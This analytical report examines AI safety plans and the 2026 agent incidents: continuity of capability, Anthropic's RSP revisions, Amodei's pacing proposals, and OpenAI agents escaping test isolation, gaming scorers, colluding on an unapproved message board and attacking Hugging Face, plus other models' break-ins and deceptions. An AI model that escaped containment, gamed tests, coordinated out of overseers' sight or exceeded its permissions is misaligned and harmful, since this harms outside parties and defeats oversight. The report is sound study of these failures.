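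The test harness was partly at fault too. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages in long games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later ran Astra with similar features and got 99.9%. In the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with reasoning effort set to "none" (35.2%) than to "low" (17.5%), which is odd if the score cleanly measures ability.

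ARC-AGI-3 thus shows a jump in a narrow ability, but the harness made the jump look later and sharper than it was. It also illustrates a weakness that Shah and colleagues identify in their own evidence. Studies of scaling usually hold the surrounding software fixed, so they miss gains that come from using a model better. If outsiders found a new way to get more out of a model already on sale, users could suddenly gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. In this case, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool already used the settings, so the benchmark lagged behind the products.

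There was a smaller surprise in software engineering. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% on the company's own benchmark in June, compared with 45.3% for the previous best model. It was the largest jump between successive leading models that Mercor had recorded, though each score has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Fable 5 raised the record on Epoch's index by less than a point, so this was another jump in a narrow domain.

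In cybersecurity, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that AI systems had exceeded its earlier trends. By itself, this shows a fast trend getting faster, and there are signs of this acceleration outside the laboratory. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the increase must reflect greater effort, because Anthropic had recruited partners to search for vulnerabilities with the model. But defenders had to cope with the sudden increase whether or not the AI systems' underlying ability had grown smoothly.

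METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over its whole series since 2019. Epoch AI tests METR's figures for acceleration on a logarithmic scale, where doubling at regular intervals appears as a straight line instead of the steepening curve it would form on an ordinary scale.

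By May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, and that its current test tasks could not measure reliably beyond that. With that test, METR could not reliably distinguish a next model that manages 20-hour tasks from one that manages month-long tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more generally that AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it. A developer who relies on testing each model before building the next needs tests that can detect the change, so the plan depends on measurement keeping up with capability as well as on gradual progress.

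The newest results look gradual. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's own figures. But OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement in its system card, as quoted by thezvi. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. Progress per unit of input may stay smooth while research effort begins to accelerate.

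### Where the assumption is weakest

The clearest break in Epoch AI's data came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 136.6 on the index, compared with 130.0 for the best earlier model. Models without this training improved by only about 6 points a year, so o1-mini was more than a year ahead of their trend when it was released. Progress at the frontier then continued at more than twice the old rate. Either computing power and algorithms had grown much more slowly before o1-mini, or the new training method got far more out of the same inputs.

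Shah and colleagues write that a radically different training method could stay within the current paradigm and still bring a discontinuous improvement, though they consider it unlikely. Reasoning models were arguably a mild case, since they brought a better technique and faster progress but did not make earlier safety work useless. A similar step from much more capable models could be harder to adapt to.

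There is also some new evidence for threshold effects. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would need many more moves than people even in games they solved. Instead, the results were almost binary, with leading models generally playing about as efficiently as people once they understood how a game worked. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The games are simple and closed, so the finding may not extend to messier work, but it resembles the kind of threshold that Shah and colleagues consider the best argument against their view.

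Even if capability rises smoothly with inputs such as computing power, developers measure it only when they train and test a new model. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If it grew a hundredfold a year, a tenfold increase would take six months, and a company that tested once a year would see a hundredfold increase between tests, ten times the increase that produced the sudden gains of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Smooth progress therefore protects a developer only if it schedules tests by the growth of inputs instead of the calendar, which competition may make difficult.

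More fundamentally, outsiders can hardly check the assumption. Companies know how much computing power they use, but research effort is harder to measure, particularly when AI systems do part of the work. If someone infers that effort from the speed of progress, any leap in capability will seem to follow from a leap in effort, so no evidence could count against continuity. To test the assumption, developers would need to record computing power, human research time and automated research separately, before seeing how capable the next model is.

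## Anthropic's portfolio and its reliance on sounding an alarm

Google DeepMind's plan postpones the problem of superintelligence until there is more evidence about it. Anthropic's plan also allows for the possibility that the problem has no solution. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a "portfolio approach" to research that covers three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the worst scenario, the company would warn the world and rely on others to stop development.

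### Three scenarios for how hard safety is

| Scenario | What is true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present harms, and perhaps help policymakers with wider disruption |
| Intermediate | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread them |
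| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly much more capable than people, or dictate its values | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail, and sound the alarm so that institutions stop dangerous development |

Anthropic expected to make progress in the easier intermediate cases by refining techniques such as Constitutional AI, its form of RLAIF. In the harder intermediate cases, its most promising approach was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. It also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might halt AI progress while safety research continued.

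The scenarios differ only in how difficult safety is. In all three, Anthropic expected rapid progress from ever larger models and thought that safety researchers needed access to the most advanced ones. Its plan also depended on other people acting. Policymakers would have to manage economic disruption in the optimistic scenario, rival developers would have to adopt safer training in the intermediate one, and institutions would have to halt development in the pessimistic one. If Anthropic had also varied whether institutions can act on a warning, the pessimistic scenario would have split into two cases, and its plan would have covered only the one in which they can.

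The two dimensions are probably related. Anthropic warned that rapid progress could disrupt society and set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. Progress that is too fast for safety research to keep up could therefore also leave institutions less able to respond.

### From failed techniques to a halt

Anthropic describes its role in the pessimistic scenario only briefly, but the plan has four linked steps. Each step depends on a different quality that makes a warning legible.

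| Step | What it needs from a warning | Does it need a functioning state? |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence that safety techniques fail | The failures are noticeable | No |
| Recognise the pessimistic scenario | Researchers can trace the failures to a problem that nobody can solve | No |
| Convince others | People outside the company understand the danger | Partly, because officials need the skill to judge the evidence |
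| Stop dangerous development | There is still time to act | Yes, wherever a developer could build such a system |

The first step in the chain can fail if the techniques appear to work. Anthropic cautioned that the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot". If its research went well, it expected to produce models that appeared aligned even in very hard tests. Those results could mean that safety was easy, or that a deceptive model was only appearing to be aligned.

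The invented figures below show why a good result could be ambiguous. A model usually passes in the optimistic scenario because it is safe, and in the pessimistic scenario because it is capable enough to pretend to be.

| Scenario (invented figures) | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 30% | 95% | 43% |
| Intermediate | 50% | 40% | 30% |
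| Pessimistic | 20% | 90% | 27% |

Passing the test makes both extremes more likely. Anthropic thought that telling them apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult with interpretability". The first step therefore relies heavily on one kind of research, interpretability. Donnelly and colleagues found in 2026 that it was still unreliable, even on conspicuous cues.

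Anthropic also planned to train harmful properties such as deception into models too small to do much damage, and measure how these properties changed with scale. This could provide an earlier warning, but only if the trend in small models continued in large ones. Like DeepMind's forecasts, the plan depends on continuity relative to inputs.

Because the signs might be hard to see, Anthropic made it a rule to always act on the assumption that it might still be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. The rule sensibly requires evidence of safety before anyone dismisses the danger, but it doesn't specify what a cautious company should do in the meantime, or when it should stop. Anthropic defined the pessimistic scenario as one in which nobody should develop very advanced AI, yet it kept building more capable models. It argued that the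 systems of 2023 posed no imminent danger, and that if later systems turned out to be very dangerous, only large models could provide compelling evidence of it.

The second step requires more than a record of failed techniques, because that record doesn't show that every possible technique would fail. This step is easier in the near-pessimistic case, because if a halt is justified while a dangerous problem remains unsolved, Anthropic doesn't need to prove that the problem is insoluble. But someone must still decide that the evidence is bad enough to justify a halt, and a company that sells AI models has a financial reason to wait for more evidence.

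The last step limits what the others can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three steps succeeds 60% of the time if the steps before it have succeeded, and that institutions then stop development 20% of the time. The whole chain would succeed 4.3% of the time. If better research and communication raised each of the first three figures to 80%, the chain would succeed 10.2% of the time, and even a perfect alarm could not raise this above 20%.

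There is a good defence of this concentration. If no safety technique can work, adding another is not a hedge, and no company can stop all the others by itself, so any plan for the pessimistic scenario must involve some collective restraint. But that restraint can begin before anyone proves that safety is impossible, and a company can also restrain itself. Anthropic promised in 2023 to make commitments of that kind.

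### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made those commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The pledge was a partial hedge against governments that would not act, because Anthropic could keep it without persuading a legislature. But it could stop only one developer, and it still needed a warning, since someone had to establish that a model was approaching a threshold.

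Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional pledge. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said that the original policy had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching the thresholds would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, and that "the world would clearly see the dangers" by the time models reached the higher ones. It said these hopes had largely not been met.

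One reason was that the thresholds were less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. It introduced the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

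This was an early trial of the third step on an easier question, because researchers can test directly whether a model helps people with biological tasks. To show that alignment techniques have failed, they may have to draw conclusions about a model that recognises tests and hides how it would behave outside them.

The other reason was political. Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and now prioritized competitiveness and growth, and that growing AI capability was not prompting action by itself. Some of the safeguards it had planned for higher levels also needed government help. It cited a RAND report that found it "currently not possible" to protect model weights (a model's learned parameters) against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Anthropic was therefore reporting problems with both legible warnings and functioning states.

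Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

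The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

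Neither commitment covers a close race against a less careful competitor, when pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Close races are realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level on Epoch AI's index in July 2026. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

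The change removes the assumption that a pause by one company makes the world safer whatever its rivals do. But the policy now relies on good information about those rivals and, in a close race, relies more on governments to stop development. The old pledge was always revocable, because Anthropic had described the policy as a living document from the start, and a promise it would have abandoned under pressure may have offered little protection. Still, a pause could have served as a warning. Outsiders who could not interpret an ambiguous biology test would have understood a leading company giving up revenue because it thought its next model was too dangerous.

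Anthropic has instead built the alarm into its published Risk Reports. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report in which the argument about competitors plays a major role. Anthropic can therefore sound the alarm and continue development, leaving it to the report's readers to respond.

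### The calls to pace development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was pessimistic about how quickly governments would respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In July, AI industry employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei linked to it in September when he proposed his own plan.

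In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he feared that equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He considered a slowdown pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

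His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: every leading developer gives outside experts ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
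- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The evaluators could strengthen the first three steps of the alarm. People outside Anthropic would see evidence from its training process and could give a warning even if the company chose not to. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei, despite his concern, did not delay Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the commitment, which OpenAI also made, but finds that the evaluators so far have less access than an employee, partly because the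 companies want to protect their intellectual property.

The other two steps rely on states more directly. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes his request for an antitrust exemption and four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that, because legislation is slow, companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. That would reduce the reliance on governments as long as every important company cooperated.

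The New Indian Express also objects that nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast AI is improving itself. Amodei uses the Cold War SALT agreements as a model, but those limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a successor AI looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in countries that admitted them.

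Pacing requires a weaker warning than the pessimistic branch does, since it depends on proof that capability is advancing faster than protection, not that safety is impossible. But Amodei expects the extra time to produce better alignment, so his plan is mainly a bet on the intermediate scenario. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Such a pause would serve as a warning, which is the role Anthropic gave up in February. It would still depend on Beijing being willing to respond, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered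 the Hardest Test*, reports that both Washington and Beijing rejected Amodei's September proposal.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and Anthropic took some steps that did not require government action. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed training its next model. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The company will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. It will also test a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research to make the next one more capable.

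According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. It is therefore a small example of restraint that needed neither a dramatic new warning nor a law. But he described these measures as experiments, and they are short. At the pace METR measured in January, six weeks is about half the time it takes for the length of task that models can complete to double.

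Amodei wants legislators to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block training or deployment when safety falls behind capability. He concedes that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. These proposals make the plan rely more on functioning states. They also require tests clear enough for a regulator to act on, and Amodei does not propose specific thresholds.

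Some critics want restraint without waiting for such tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban passed in advance would not depend on recognising the pessimistic scenario in time, but it would depend even more on governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or why Anthropic would notice if it were not and then stop. Anthropic could act on this promise without a government, but only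 if it recognised danger that it once warned might be sudden and hard to spot. The promise also shifts the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it would treat the pessimistic scenario as a live possibility until evidence ruled it out, whereas Amodei now proposes to continue until Anthropic stops believing that safe development is possible.

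## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of warnings

Anthropic's promise to stop if it recognises danger depends on people noticing the danger, tracing its cause, agreeing on what it means and acting in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. By late October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems. These incidents show how each of the four steps works in practice.

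### An attack that began in a safety test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, got out of their isolated environment, and shared what they learned on an unapproved message board.

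In August METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

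Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert of 27 June. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf gave the dates of the attack to Reuters, and Saunders relays them in *AIPolitics 25*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
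| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, and its repairs happen to erase the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
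| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses that its models were responsible |

### Who noticed, and who traced the cause

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. By then it had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, reports that Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated, but it did not know which one. Tens of thousands of automated actions are much easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic that someone started with AI's help.

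People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. One team saw the message board in late May, and in June responders traced an alert to agents that were using it. But the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know the board existed, so their team repaired the faults it could see and testing resumed. Wei Dai calls a problem legible only if the people who make the decisions understand it. By that definition the problem was not legible to these leaders, although others at OpenAI had known about parts of it for about six weeks before the attack.

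*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had also raised the underlying weakness, telling executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had been happening internally for a while.

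OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers within a day of starting to investigate the alert of 19 July, but took longer to explain why they did it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. According to the early public account, the agents had stolen information that helped them score higher. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she too expected to find agents looking for answer keys when she joined METR's investigation.

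The agents had already found a way to produce the answer to any task. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly assumed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their scores.

The deeper causes are less certain. OpenAI reports that probing of the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. METR's investigators did not check this. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour in connection with the Hugging Face attack. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used message boards since May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,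 METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that next time METR wants permission to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour.

### Why the protections failed together

OpenAI had several protections that could have stopped the attack. The test environment was supposed to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another. For its public products, OpenAI uses system prompts, automatic review of risky actions and classifiers for dangerous behaviour. It monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its staff used. But neither the product safeguards nor the reasoning monitors were running on these evaluations.

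The common cause was OpenAI's reliance on the isolated environment. Evaluators have a reason to remove restrictions because they want to see everything a model can do. Removing them seems safe as long as the model cannot get out. OpenAI therefore had many safeguards as a company but far fewer in this setting, and most of those depended on the isolation. The isolation had a weak point because the separate test environments shared an internal software service, which agents used both to communicate and to reach the internet.

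OpenAI later estimated how much the missing layers could have helped. ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI used the August version of the monitor for this calculation, after it had studied the attack, so the July version might have done worse.

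Failures at three other companies involved the same outside evaluator, even though the companies compete and each has its own safety staff. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies' systems. According to Irregular, the Meta case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

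### Incidents that took months to surface

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | May | 18 September | Google, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
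| Agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Transluce, a research laboratory |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip about a murder to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 invents identities to get malicious software approved | Summer | 23 October | Anthropic |

The public learned of the Medicare incident 98 days after it happened, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said nobody's personal information was exposed. The incident took place more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had recognised and investigated it immediately, it would have provided a warning before that attack, with little harm done.

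Anthropic's disclosures show that finding incidents depends heavily on someone searching the records. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three break-ins it had found by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth in September. The two October cases were of a different kind. In one, Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it submitted a tip to a police site, which marked it as spam. In the other, AISI was testing Mythos 5, and Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from its attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

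Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and its case became public fastest. The others emerged when a company reviewed old records, a newspaper asked questions, outside researchers investigated or a government made a statement. Minor incidents will probably surface more slowly, because they do little damage and nobody is looking for them. But a safety plan based on learning from minor incidents before a major one requires that they be reported quickly. Many may remain unknown. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News, a lawsuit that California filed in November alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but made only 27 public. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the suit singled it out over a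 problem every major laboratory had identified.

### What observers thought it meant

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It took the attack as evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

Cotra, giving her personal view, goes much further. Six months before the July attack, a typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. She thinks the attack feels more than halfway from there to an AI takeover in which agents first take control of the AI company. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company. They would also have to want to do this, but she thinks another increase of the same size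 in their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could be enough.

Klonick thinks this way of telling the story leads regulators to the wrong remedies. She argues that OpenAI's disclosure doubled as an advertisement, because it presented a failure of control as proof of how powerful its models were. That framing makes a kill switch look like the answer, and two members of Congress proposed one the day after the disclosure. In her view, the real problem was that the company disabled its own safeguards, built its containment badly and exposed another firm to harm, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She would require companies to report incidents, submit their testing to independent audits and meet security standards for internal tests, and she would make them liable for harm to others. She adds that choosing well now matters because rules are hard to replace once they exist,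 as website cookie notices show.

The August reports bore out much of what Klonick suspected about OpenAI's controls when she wrote in July. They fit less well with her conclusion that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The agents spent days looking for ways out. Some wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised and carried on, while others recognised the same thing and refused to take part. A company could fix every known weakness and still have a model that looks for new ones. Klonick's proposals would be useful whichever explanation is right.

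An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who have long criticised apocalyptic claims about technology, is sceptical for a different reason. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They were given impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, and they used tactics that training had taught and rewarded. The essay emphasises that every high-profile incident came from a test designed to push models to their limits, as test flights do with prototype aircraft. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and treats misuse by people as the greater concern.

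OpenAI's hundredfold figure supports the point about safeguards. But a prototype's test flight does not normally damage a stranger's property, and Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip while doing ordinary tasks on the web. Companies also tend to test their most capable models and use them internally before selling them, so tests may be where the danger appears first. Whether a system acted of its own volition also settles little, because behaviour that training has rewarded can be just as hard to stop as behaviour the system has somehow chosen.

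Others drew nearly opposite lessons. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with a commercial model, but the model's guardrails got in the way, and an open Chinese model did the job instead. CEPA's *Cybersecurity* concludes from this that policymakers should not rush into laws that keep capable models from defenders. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero". He recommends sharing models openly as part of the answer to AI risk, and his company's business depends on such sharing.

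Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) had warned that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people would struggle to identify early warnings and might raise false alarms. They divide loss of control into three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. The Hugging Face attack would probably belong in the lowest, which they call deviation. Booth reports that state laws in California and New York also use harm as the measure, requiring companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cotra focuses on what the agents attempted and how well they cooperated. By her measure, an incident can be alarming even if it does little damage, and a warning that comes before the damage has to be of this kind.

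Most of these observers could agree that OpenAI should have contained and monitored its tests better, but they disagreed about whether the attack is evidence about more powerful systems. A government would need to know that before restricting the development of such systems.

### What the companies paused

Before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI had already shut down one internal deployment after finding that the model had escaped its environment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a broader pause on 18 August. It covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models that OpenAI planned to release. The company used the time to strengthen its security and moved staff to safety work. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

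OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. On 27 June, on-call staff decided that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 28 September it said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown unauthorised behaviour in tests. By November it was training research models without live internet access and had a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If that system becomes unavailable, the output of the most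 capable research models also stops.

OpenAI did much better in September than in July. Its own monitors detected the problem, and the company stopped work without waiting for a victim to complain. But this account comes from OpenAI, and the isolation had failed again two months after the attack. The new arrangements also rely heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning, which OpenAI has found less informative in Astra than in its predecessor. The pauses were voluntary and lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end them. Anthropic later delayed pretraining for longer, but Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident.

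### Whether warnings change policy

Before the incidents, researchers at MIRI had doubted that a warning would help much. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives three reasons. First, warnings tend to be unclear. AI systems had already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, but only some of the time and in contrived settings, so people could dismiss each case. Second, a disaster that people survive will probably come from a fairly weak system, and they may fix that system's faults without restricting the development of stronger ones. They may even decide that they need more capable AI for protection. Third, societies often respond badly to shocks. COVID-19 might have started with a laboratory leak, yet the pandemic did not lead the world to ban the riskiest research on viruses.

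The events of 2026 count at least partly against the first reason. OpenAI stopped training runs that it wanted to finish, at considerable cost, and Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development. The second reason has held up better. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for defence, and it now has teams of models test its barriers. These steps are sensible, but they respond to insecure software and poor containment, and OpenAI could take both while building much more powerful models as fast as before.

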